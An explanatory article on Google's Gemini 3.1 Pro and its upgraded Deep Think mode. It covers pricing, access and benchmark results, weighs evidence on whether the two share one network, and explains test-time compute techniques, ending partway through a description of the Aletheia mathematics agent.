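# Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think: The Model They Share and Why It Was Released

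## Gemini 3 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro: what each product is

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large language model that Google released in preview on 19 February 2026. It belongs to Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot of the same name, and it succeeded Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship for the previous three months. On 12 February, Google had upgraded Deep Think, a slow and expensive mode in which a Gemini model uses far more computation before it answers. Google's launch post for the new model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, calls it the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results.

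### Models that reason before they answer

A large language model is a program that extends text using a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the network predicts text well. The program splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and produces its output one token at a time.

All the Gemini 3 models are reasoning models. Unlike early chatbots, which went straight to the answer, a reasoning model first writes out its working, breaking the problem down, trying an approach and checking it. Users often see little of this working, but Google's price page shows that developers are charged for it, as "thinking tokens", at the same rate as the rest of the output.

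Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. More of it usually helps, up to a point, but it can get very expensive. An early and extreme example is OpenAI's o3 model, which attempted a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that a preview version of o3 solved 76% of the puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

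Training is the other way to get better answers, and it happens before any user asks a question. In pre-training, the network learns from a very large collection of web pages, code, images, audio and video. Post-training then uses more selective material. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions examples of instructions, data on which responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the network makes attempts and training reinforces those that score well. (A model card is a developer's description of a model, its test results and its safety evaluations.) Some of the reinforcement learning used data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. A developer can run more post-training on an existing network instead of starting over, so an improved version can follow within months.

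A model is a trained network whose parameters stay fixed while it answers. A mode is a procedure for running the model, which sets how many attempts the system makes, how long each may run, and how it picks or combines the results. Changing the mode can improve the answers without changing the model, just as a chess program plays better with an hour per move than with a minute.

Deep Think is a mode in this sense. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes it in the Gemini 3 Pro card as "an optional setting" that improves problem-solving "at time of inference". When Deep Think opened to Gemini app subscribers in December 2025, they chose the model and the mode separately. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025), a product director at Google, told them to pick "Deep Think" in the prompt bar and Gemini 3 Pro in the model menu. Doshi attributed the mode's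 results to "parallel reasoning", meaning that the system explores several hypotheses at once.

It can be hard to separate the network from the mode, because a developer may post-train a network specifically to make good use of a mode, and the resulting improvement belongs partly to each. Google has also used the name "Deep Think" for more than one system. Its February announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, credited "specialized versions of Deep Think" with the company's gold-medal results at mathematics and programming contests in 2025.

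### Four releases in three months

| Date | Release | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, in preview, with the first test results for Gemini 3 Deep Think | The model: app users, developers and enterprises. The mode: safety testers |
| 4 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Subscribers to Google AI Ultra |
| 12 February 2026 | The upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | Subscribers to Google AI Ultra and selected testers |
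| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in preview | App users, developers and enterprises |

Google published the first two sets of results, for Gemini 3 Pro and its Deep Think mode, in one post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025). It held Deep Think back for a few weeks to allow "extra time for safety evaluations". Deep Think is older than Gemini 3. *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* (9to5Google, 2025) dates the previous version, which ran on Gemini 2.5, to August 2025.

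The order reversed in February, when the mode came out first and the model a week later. This made the names confusing, because Google announced the 12 February upgrade as "Gemini 3 Deep Think", the name it had used for the December version, and only later numbered it 3.1. "The February Deep Think" is a clearer name for the upgraded version.

Google released both Pro models as previews. Anyone with access can use a preview, but Google may still change it and sets tighter limits on how many requests a developer can send. Google offers generally available models for stable production use. It promised general availability for Gemini 3.1 Pro "soon", but said it first wanted to "validate these updates" and make further progress on agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself). Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* still lists Gemini 3.1 Pro under its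 preview name, even though the guide's code samples already use the later Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Who could use the February Deep Think, and for how much

Consumers needed Google AI Ultra, the company's top subscription, to use Deep Think. *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025) gave the US price as $249.99 a month, and it was still about that in February 2026. The fee also covered other services, including video generation, 30 terabytes of storage and YouTube Premium, so it is a poor guide to what Deep Think alone was worth or what it cost Google to run.

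After the upgrade, Google listed "Deep Think 3.1" on a help page with a maximum of 10 prompts a day, each with a context window of 192,000 tokens. The context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at one time, and 192,000 tokens is a little under 300 pages of text by Google's own conversion. The same subscriber could send up to 500 prompts a day to the ordinary Pro model, with a context window of a million tokens. Deep Think was also slow, and the December version usually took a few minutes per answer.

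For the first time, Google also let some outside developers use the mode through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Google chose them from researchers, engineers and enterprises that applied to an early access programme. The announcement did not include a price for this access.

In May 2026, Google cut the original Ultra plan to $200 a month and added a $100 plan that also included Deep Think, according to *Google I/O*, an article on the technology site Thurrott. Google has since announced a switch from daily prompt limits to allowances based on computation, and warns that Deep Think uses up a subscriber's allowance faster.

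### Who could use Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for how much

Gemini 3.1 Pro was available to far more people than Deep Think. Developers could use it through the API and Google's programming tools, such as AI Studio and Antigravity, and enterprises could use it through Google's cloud services. Consumers could use it in the Gemini app, and Pro and Ultra subscribers could also use it in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant. People without a subscription had "basic access" to the Pro model, and subscribers had 30, 100 or 500 prompts a day depending on the plan, according to the same help page that capped Deep Think at 10 prompts a day.

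Developers paid by the token. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists rates of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 and $18 for longer ones. The API had no free tier, but batch processing, for work that could wait, cost half as much. For example, a 10,000-token prompt (about 15 pages) that led to 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer combined would cost 2 cents for input and 24 cents for output at the standard rate.

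The November 2025 version of Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists the same four rates for Gemini 3 Pro, along with the same size limits and the same knowledge cutoff of January 2025. A developer who switched models therefore paid the same price per token, though the bill could still change if the new model used more or fewer tokens on the same task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens of input and produces up to 65,536 tokens of output, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, its page in Google's developer documentation. People round these limits to 1 million and 64,000. A million tokens is about 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code. The input can include images, audio, video and PDF files, but the output is text only.

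Developers can also choose how much the model reasons, through a setting called the thinking level. Gemini 3.1 Pro has three:

- *Low* keeps reasoning short, for simple instructions and for chat, where speed matters most.
- *Medium* suits moderately hard tasks. Gemini 3 Pro lacked this level at launch, when Google listed it as "coming soon".
- *High* allows the deepest reasoning and is the default, so a developer who sets nothing gets it.

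The levels are what Google calls "relative allowances", not fixed numbers of tokens, so the model still reasons for longer on a hard question than on an easy one at the same level. The price per token is the same at every level, so the high level costs more only because the model produces more tokens.

Deep Think is a reasoning mode separate from the three levels in the API, not a fourth level above high. Google sells it separately, with its own access rules, and *Gemini Takes the Lead*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also makes this distinction. "Gemini 3.1 Pro at high" and "Deep Think" are therefore two different ways of using inference compute. Comparing their scores measures what Deep Think adds to a model that already reasons at length, which is a smaller step than the one from no reasoning to Deep Think.

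### What ARC-AGI-2 asks of a model

Google led both February announcements with results on several tests. One of these, ARC-AGI-2, is especially useful for distinguishing the model from the mode. It succeeds the puzzles that o3 attempted in 2024. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and checks commercial models' scores on unpublished puzzles.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing the output cell by cell. Here is an invented puzzle, much easier than the real ones, with grids only three cells wide:

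| | Input, upper row | Input, lower row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | black, white, white | red, blue, green | red, red, red |
| Example 2 | white, white, black | yellow, red, blue | blue, blue, blue |
| Test | white, black, white | green, yellow, red | ? |

In both examples, the black cell marks a position and the colour beneath it fills the output, so the answer to the test is yellow, yellow, yellow. The first example also fits the rule "repeat the leftmost colour", but the second rules that out, since the leftmost colour there is yellow.

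Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and often combine several rules. Chollet and colleagues describe one in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each into a hole of the same shape. None of this takes specialist knowledge. The designers tried to make every puzzle unlike the others and unlike anything a model could have memorised, so a high score should reflect working out new rules.

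People find the puzzles manageable. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the foundation tested them on more than 400 members of the public and kept for scoring only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Test-takers spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test grid. In May 2025, the best AI models that Chollet and colleagues listed scored 3%, which they regarded as little more than noise. Nine months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 77% and the February Deep Think about 85%.

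The foundation scores commercial models on a set of 120 puzzles. Each puzzle is worth a little under a percentage point, so a gap of a point or two between systems means little. The foundation also reports what each system spent per puzzle, because exhaustive search could eventually solve the puzzles given unlimited resources, and the foundation does not count that as intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that connected points on the foundation's charts show one model at different reasoning levels, and that the gains usually flatten out as reasoning time grows. Cost gives a rough measure of inference compute, which the score alone does not provide.

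Two questions remain about the February releases. The first is whether the February Deep Think ran Gemini 3.1 Pro itself or a close relative, and how much of the improvement came from the new network rather than the mode. The second is why Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro only three months after Gemini 3 Pro, which was still in preview. Google had never before given a Gemini model a version number ending in ".1". Google's documents are less specific about the first question than the phrase "core intelligence" suggests.

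## What Google's documents say about the underlying model

Five Google texts are relevant to how Gemini 3.1 Pro and the February Deep Think are related: two announcements, a note on test methods, a model card and a product page. Google did not name the model behind the upgraded mode in the first announcement, but it names Gemini 3.1 Pro on the product page. The three texts in between are less direct, and journalists and commentators interpret them differently.

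### From the first announcement to the product page

On 12 February, Google announced an upgrade to "Gemini 3 Deep Think, our specialized reasoning mode", without naming an underlying model. It described the upgrade's development only as work "in close partnership with scientists and researchers" on problems that have messy data or no single correct answer. The scientists may have supplied problems for training a network, or they may have tried the mode and reported where it failed, but Google did not say.

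Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a technical note from the same month, describes the tests precisely. For example, it specifies that the programming test used 222 contest problems and that the Mathematical Olympiad result is an average over four runs. It is much vaguer about the system tested, which it calls only "Gemini 3 Deep Think" or "the Gemini model".

A week later, in the launch post for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google wrote that it was releasing the "upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", followed by a colon and the new model's name. "Core intelligence" is an informal term that by itself could mean a set of training methods or a network, but the colon equates it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that developers could start using that day. The sentence implies that Deep Think's results depended on the new model, but doesn't specify how much the mode added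 or whether Google trained the network further before using it in Deep Think. In the same post, Google called the model a "more capable baseline", which fits the idea of a network that a mode can improve on.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is more specific about which model Gemini 3.1 Pro was built from. Its "Model dependencies" entry reads, in full, "Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro." The same entry in the earlier card for Gemini 3 Pro described that model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The change of wording suggests that Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro by modifying or fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, and did not train it from scratch.

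The new card repeats the phrase "based on Gemini 3 Pro" under architecture, training data, hardware and software, and refers readers to the older card for details. In the older card, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Pro as a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a "sparse mixture-of-experts". Such a network has groups of parameters that specialise during training, and it uses only a few of these groups for each token, so the developer can make the network larger without a proportional increase in computation per token. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) also describes the new model as a mixture of experts, probably based on the older card, since the new one adds nothing about architecture.

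The new card also describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as one model that can run with or without Deep Think. Google DeepMind reports a full safety evaluation of "Gemini 3.1 Pro (focusing on Deep Think mode)" and includes the findings for the mode in a table of results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ran extra tests of the model's hacking skills "with and without Deep Think mode" and compared the two after accounting for inference costs, which makes sense if the mode is mainly a way of using more compute for inference.

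The last of the five texts, Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, describes a reasoning mode "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro, our most intelligent model yet". This is the plainest statement in the five texts about which network Deep Think uses. The page has no date, but Google must have written that line after announcing Gemini 3.1 Pro and before releasing a stronger model.

The page also shows that "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think" was a new name for an existing system. The results under that name are labelled "Feb 2026" and include 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, 48.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions) and a rating of 3455 on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Google had announced the same figures on 12 February for "Gemini 3 Deep Think". The examples are also the same: a Rutgers mathematician who used the mode to review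 a paper, a Duke laboratory that grows crystals, and a Google engineer who designs physical components.

### Why observers thought only the mode had changed

In December, "Gemini 3 Deep Think" meant Gemini 3 Pro running in Deep Think mode. Google kept the name in February even though the underlying model had changed, so for a week outsiders had good reason to believe that Google had improved the mode without changing the model.

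| Date | Name of the product | Network, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Not stated |
| After 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Google made the misunderstanding more likely by comparing the upgraded mode's scores with those of Gemini 3 Pro, so the results looked like a test of one model with and without a better mode. Google could hardly have included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had not yet announced, but readers couldn't know it was missing. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*, a news report from that week, describes an upgrade to a "specialized thinking mode" and reproduces the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, but does not mention a new underlying model. Google's product page still uses Gemini 3 Pro for comparison,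 even though it names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model underneath.

In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls mistakenly believing, as others did, that the upgraded Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with better scaffolding. A scaffold is the software around a model that, for instance, sends it the same question many times and compares the answers.

Mowshowitz also quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who responded that week to complaints that Google had released the upgrade without safety results. Brown argued that AI companies should measure what a model can do when someone spends a lot on inference, such as $1,000 with a very good scaffold. If that were normal practice, Brown wrote, releasing Deep Think would probably change little about safety relative to Gemini 3 Pro, except that casual users could more easily access a good scaffold.

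That comparison only works if both systems use the same network. If Deep Think had been Gemini 3 Pro plus a scaffold, any developer with access to Gemini 3 Pro could have tried to build something similar. Because it used a new network, an outside developer would also have had to make up for Gemini 3 Pro being a weaker model. Brown's general point about measuring inference compute holds either way, but the February Deep Think turned out to be a poor example of it.

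The scores were one clue that the underlying model had changed. Doshi reported at the time that the December version of Deep Think had reached 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, and the February version reached 84.6%. That is a large gain in ten weeks for a better mode alone. Mowshowitz wrote that, in retrospect, jumps of this size made more sense if there was a new model underneath.

### Three ways the two products could be related

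Once Google had announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was clear that the two products were connected, but accounts of the connection varied. There are three main possibilities:

- *Same model:* the February Deep Think is Gemini 3.1 Pro, run with more inference compute.
- *Distillation:* Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro by training it on Deep Think's outputs.
- *Common origin:* both products come from one improved model, and Google gave the Deep Think version extra training.

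Google's documents most directly support the view that Gemini 3.1 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think are the same model. The model card describes tests of one model with and without Deep Think mode, and the product page describes the mode as running on top of that model. This also fits the older model card, in which Google DeepMind called Deep Think an optional setting that takes effect at inference. If Google still used the term that way three months later, a second network isn't needed to explain the documents.

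Commentators have put this more firmly than Google has. Mowshowitz calls the February Deep Think "a runtime configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro", which would mean that only the settings and the surrounding software differ. *Gemini Takes the Lead* more cautiously calls Gemini 3.1 Pro "the basis of" the mode's recent gains, which is closer to Google's own wording. "Built on top of" would naturally describe an unchanged network inside a scaffold, but it could also describe one that Google had trained a little further for the purpose.

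In **distillation**, a developer trains one model, the student, on a stronger system's answers to a large number of questions. The stronger system is called the teacher, and the developer may discard any of its answers that fail a check before training the student on the rest. A slow mode like Deep Think can make a good teacher because training on a solution it found after exploring many approaches may help an ordinary model find similar ones in a single attempt. Users would then get some of the benefit of the slow mode at a much lower price.

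Some press accounts point in this direction, though without using the word. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the "technical foundation for this new model". VentureBeat, citing Google's blog post, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on lessons from the Deep Think series and uses techniques from earlier and more recent versions. It also calls the model's high thinking level a "mini version" of Deep Think. Given these accounts and the order of the two releases, one could imagine that Google upgraded Deep Think first and spent the next seven days transferring its abilities to a cheaper model.

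Google's launch post supports none of this. It doesn't mention lessons or techniques from Deep Think, and Swagath's sentence reverses Google's statement that the new model made the Deep Think results possible. The product page also casts doubt on a seven-day transfer. If the February Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, then some version of Gemini 3.1 Pro already existed on 12 February, when the mode went on sale. The seven days are the time between two announcements, which is little evidence of when Google trained anything.

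Even without that evidence, it seems very unlikely that Google could have generated the training material, trained the model and tested it in the week before the launch. According to the card, the testing included manual attacks on the model by specialist teams, checks against child-safety thresholds and an evaluation for severe risks.

Google could instead have used the December Deep Think, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, to produce training data for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This version of the distillation account is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the documents conflicts with it. On training data, the new card refers readers to the older one, which lists "AI-generated synthetic data" among the sources. That category could include Deep Think's solutions, but it covers almost anything written by a model, so it gives no specific reason to believe that this distillation happened. Neither do the other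 documents.

**Common origin.** The idea that Google trained a special version of the network for Deep Think has some precedent. In a post that Simon Willison (2025) recorded on his blog, Logan Kilpatrick of Google announced the August 2025 Deep Think as "our SOTA model with parallel thinking" (SOTA means "state of the art") and said that it had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. He then corrected this, saying that subscribers were getting a faster variation of the gold-medal model, while a group of mathematicians would get the full one. Google was therefore running at least two versions of Deep Think that summer. It is unclear from the post whether they had different weights (parameters) or only used different amounts of computation.

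Google's February wording is also compatible with special training. It called Deep Think "specialized", and the work with scientists could have produced training data. SiliconANGLE's coverage hints that both products came from a separate core, saying that the core intelligence that "underpins" Gemini 3.1 Pro first appeared in Deep Think. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* stays closer to the launch post and describes the new model itself as the improved intelligence that also powers Deep Think.

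Google's texts are evidence against a "common origin" in the sense that the two products were each trained separately from an unnamed parent. The launch post identifies the core with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the product page puts Deep Think on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no document mentions a parent other than Gemini 3 Pro. But every sentence in the five texts could still be true if Google finished Gemini 3.1 Pro, trained a copy of it further, and used the copy in Deep Think. The model card fits this possibility least well because it treats Deep Think as part of the same model, though a company might well describe a lightly retrained copy that way.

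The same-model account therefore fits best, because it is consistent with the card and the product page as written and requires no training step that Google hasn't mentioned. The main uncertainty is whether Deep Think uses Gemini 3.1 Pro exactly as developers receive it or a copy with some extra training. If there was extra training, part of the score difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think would come from that training rather than from longer or parallel reasoning.

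### What Google has not disclosed

*Gemini Takes the Lead* lists the parameter count, architectural details and training methods as undisclosed. Three gaps are especially relevant to how the products are related.

Google has not published the parameter count of Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A mixture-of-experts model has two such counts. The total affects how much the network can store, and the number used for each token affects how much computation it takes to run. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro have the same prices and token limits, as one would expect if they were the same size, but this is only weak evidence because Google can set prices for commercial reasons.

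**What Google retrained.** "Based on Gemini 3 Pro" could mean that Google continued training the finished Gemini 3 Pro, that it went back to the pre-trained network and repeated the post-training with better methods or more problems, or that it added another round of pre-training. The unchanged knowledge cutoff fits improved post-training, since a large new round of pre-training would have been an obvious chance to add more recent text. But the cutoff doesn't prove this, because a developer can also pre-train further on older material.

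VentureBeat infers from the benchmark results that reinforcement learning played a central role in training, because the gains are large on coding and other tasks where a computer can check the answer and supply a clear reward. This is a reasonable guess, but Google had already used reinforcement learning on Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't by itself explain why the new model is better. The improvement would have to come from more training, better data or changes to the methods, and Google has published no details of any of these.

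Google has neither confirmed nor denied that the two products run identical weights. Even without special training for Deep Think, the weights could differ. Developers save many versions of a network during training, and Google may have used one version in Deep Think on 12 February and a slightly later one in the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview a week afterwards. Outsiders can't check, because both products run on Google's servers and users see only the answers. Different answers to the same question would prove little, since Deep Think mode changes the answers even when the weights are the same. To settle the matter, Google would have to state which version each product used and whether the one in Deep Think had any training of its own.

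## How Deep Think gets more out of the same model

The software around a model can greatly raise its scores without changing the model's weights. In 2025, two researchers, Huang and Yang, wrote software that made existing models attempt the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, check their own proofs and repair them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this software could raise Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or Grok 4 to gold-medal standard. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) gives the result as five problems out of six, well above what the same models managed without the software. For comparison, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same Olympiad, too low for a medal. Huang and Yang could not retrain these models, so the gain came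 from how they ran them.

Google has never described Deep Think's procedure in that much detail, but researchers have studied most of the techniques it could use. Their results explain where the gains come from and why they run out.

### Letting one line of reasoning run longer

The simplest technique is to let the model write more working before it answers, but this helps only up to a point. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the researchers' software prompted it to continue until it had used a set budget of tokens. Most agents improved at first, then their accuracy levelled off or fell, and some got worse from the start. Agents that solved a task with a small budget sometimes failed it with a larger one. Li and colleagues think this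 is partly because the growing record of earlier steps interferes with the model's reasoning. Chance also played a part, since every run started from scratch and could take a worse path.

These agents had to continue after they tried to stop, and tool output filled much of their context. A model working on a self-contained mathematics problem may keep benefiting from additional reasoning for longer than they did. Still, a developer with a lot of compute has good reason to consider using more than a single chain of reasoning.

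### Making several attempts and choosing one

The usual alternative is to run the model several times on the same question. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, each run can take a different approach.

Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem with probability 0.3, and that its attempts are independent. Eight attempts all fail with probability 0.7^8, or about 0.06, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or about 0.94. But the user wants one answer, not eight. If the system picks one of the eight at random, it is still right only 30% of the time. The gain therefore depends on recognising the right answer, and how well a system does that makes an enormous difference:

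| How the system picks from the eight attempts | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| At random | 30% |
| Majority vote, if all wrong attempts agree with each other | 6%, not counting ties |
| Most common answer, if no two wrong attempts agree | At least 74% |
| At random from those that pass one imperfect check | 65% |
| At random from those that pass two such checks | 83% |
| Perfect recognition of a right answer | 94% |

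Voting, which researchers call self-consistency, takes the least computation of the ways to choose among attempts. The system returns the answer that most attempts agree on. This works well when the wrong answers differ from one another, but does harm when the model usually makes the same mistake. It is also little help with proofs, since two correct proofs of the same theorem can look quite different.

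In the rows with checks, each check is assumed to accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. With one check, extra attempts soon stop helping. Even unlimited attempts would raise the success rate to only 66%, because the check keeps accepting wrong answers at the same rate. Adding a second independent check helps much more, but in about 8% of cases no attempt passes both checks and the system has nothing to return.

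*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics by running the same check several times and accepting a proof only if it passes every time. More runs catch more faulty proofs but also reject more sound ones, so the right number depends on which mistake is worse for the user.

Choosing the right attempt is a bottleneck. Li and colleagues found that running agents several times on each task made at least one success more likely, but the agents often failed to pick the successful run. They call this shortfall the "verification gap".

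The choice is easier when a task provides a way to check answers. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a system can test a proposed rule on the example grids and discard any rule that fails to reproduce them. Doshi noted that the December Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 "with code execution", so it could have written candidate rules as programs and run them, though Google did not say whether it did. Answers to hard questions about history or chemistry usually can't be checked this way.

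In ordinary repeated sampling, one attempt can't use what another has discovered, as *BatchParScale* (2026) points out. A system could instead show the model several partial solutions and ask it to combine the best parts, rather than just picking one attempt. Researchers are also working on better checkers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes one that looks at all the candidates together, because similar reasoning in several of them is evidence about which is right. *V1* (2026) describes a single model that both writes the candidates and checks them.

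### When attempts share the same mistakes

The 94% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model rarely are. If the model misreads a question once, it will probably misread it again.

Suppose, for example, that the model solves each problem in one half of the set with probability 0.6 and can never solve any in the other half. Its average is still 0.3. Eight attempts per problem will solve nearly all of the first half at least once and none of the second, so even perfect recognition of correct answers can't raise the score above about 50%.

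Researchers measure the effect with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the attempts' errors are independent and 1 if the attempts always fail together. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study based on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the number of independent votes that N attempts are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes. In the example of the two halves, ρ is about 0.43, so eight attempts count as two.

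Real correlations can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors of small models on Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 attempts were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't work in the competition study. Using a more capable model mattered more than any such trick.

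AI models that check answers also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families and found that the panel was not meaningfully better than its best single member. In Deep Think, the same network probably both proposes answers and judges them, so a misconception that produces a wrong answer could also lead the model to approve it.

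### Why a better model changes what the mode can add

A mode like Deep Think can improve results only where the underlying model fails. If a single attempt is right 95% of the time, even a perfect mode can raise accuracy by only five percentage points.

In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with short numerical answers. Deep Think scored 99.2%, a gain of 11 points out of a possible 12. On Humanity's Last Exam, Deep Think raised the score from 21.6% to 34.8%, a slightly larger gain that still left most questions unsolved. If a later model scored 99% on AIME without Deep Think, the mode could add at most one point there, even if it were just as effective as before.

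On very hard problems, by contrast, a better network can make the mode far more useful. If each attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, eight independent attempts have a less than 1% chance of producing a success. If a better network raises the rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%. So the February Deep Think's scores can't be cleanly divided into a part from the model and a part from the mode, because how much each adds depends on the other.

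### What Google has disclosed about the procedure

Google's fullest public description of Deep Think dates from August 2025, when it released the Gemini 2.5 version. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and can revise or combine them before it answers. In December, Google also referred to "iterative rounds of reasoning", according to 9to5Google. Combining ideas requires the lines of reasoning to share information at some point, so Deep Think seems to do more than make separate attempts and take a vote.

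The 2.5 version combined a way of running Gemini 2.5 Pro with further training. Google developed reinforcement learning techniques that encouraged the model to use its longer reasoning paths. The 2.5 Deep Think card also describes additional training on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. It is unclear whether the model saw these solutions during training or could consult them while answering. Willison quotes Google as saying that the instructions for the slower gold-medal version also included general hints on Olympiad problems.

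The gains listed in the 2.5 card therefore combine the effects of the mode and the extra training. In the Olympiad comparison, the ordinary model also had help from repeated attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6% was a "best of 32" result, while Deep Think scored 60.7%, almost twice as much, with one final answer per problem.

By November 2025, Google DeepMind listed the same three kinds of reinforcement learning data for Gemini 3 Pro. The ordinary model was apparently now getting the training that had set Deep Think apart in August. This makes it more plausible that Deep Think in the Gemini 3 generation is mainly a way of running the model.

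Google DeepMind's mathematics researchers leave it unclear whether Deep Think also received its own training. Feng and colleagues write that they "trained a stronger model", which they call the January 2026 advanced version of Deep Think. That suggests special training, but they also compare systems that use "the same base model", which implies that Deep Think is something built around a network. In the acknowledgements of *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) thank the Gemini Post-Training team for building Deep Think's foundational model. That fits a shared network but doesn't rule out further training for the mode.

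Feng and colleagues also measured how Deep Think's scores change with more compute, which is easy to adjust because the mode explores ideas in parallel. At each level of compute, they ran it once on each of 30 Olympiad-level problems, without tools, and human experts graded the proofs. Scores kept rising as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the compute the July 2025 version did to reach the same score. Google attributes this reduction to the stronger model and to unspecified technical improvements, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But it suggests that six months of development can replace a very large amount of inference compute.

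Google has not disclosed how many lines of reasoning the February Deep Think runs, whether each has access to the others, or what chooses or merges the results. Outside research can't fill these gaps. The Fermi study used small models, and the system in the mathematics competition ran on a single GPU, so neither correlation figure necessarily applies to a large network that Google has trained to explore different hypotheses. Such studies also can't show which of the known techniques Google uses, since several of them could produce the same rise in scores.

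*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists what a developer should disclose before anyone attributes a gain to a particular cause, including the search budget and the version of the checker. It also warns that scores from longer reasoning and scores from repeated sampling measure different things. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI's Brown proposes a partial remedy, which is for developers to publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. The mathematics results come close to doing this, but Google's launch announcement for the February Deep Think gave only single scores.

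### Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Deep Think

The best public view of what Google can build around a Gemini model is Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Luong and Mirrokni announced on 11 February 2026, the day before the Deep Think upgrade. It has three parts, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model:

1. The generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The verifier looks for flaws and decides whether the solution is correct, needs minor fixes or is critically flawed.
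3. The reviser makes minor fixes and sends the solution back to the verifier. If the flaw is critical, the generator starts again.

The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, Aletheia can report that it has no solution.

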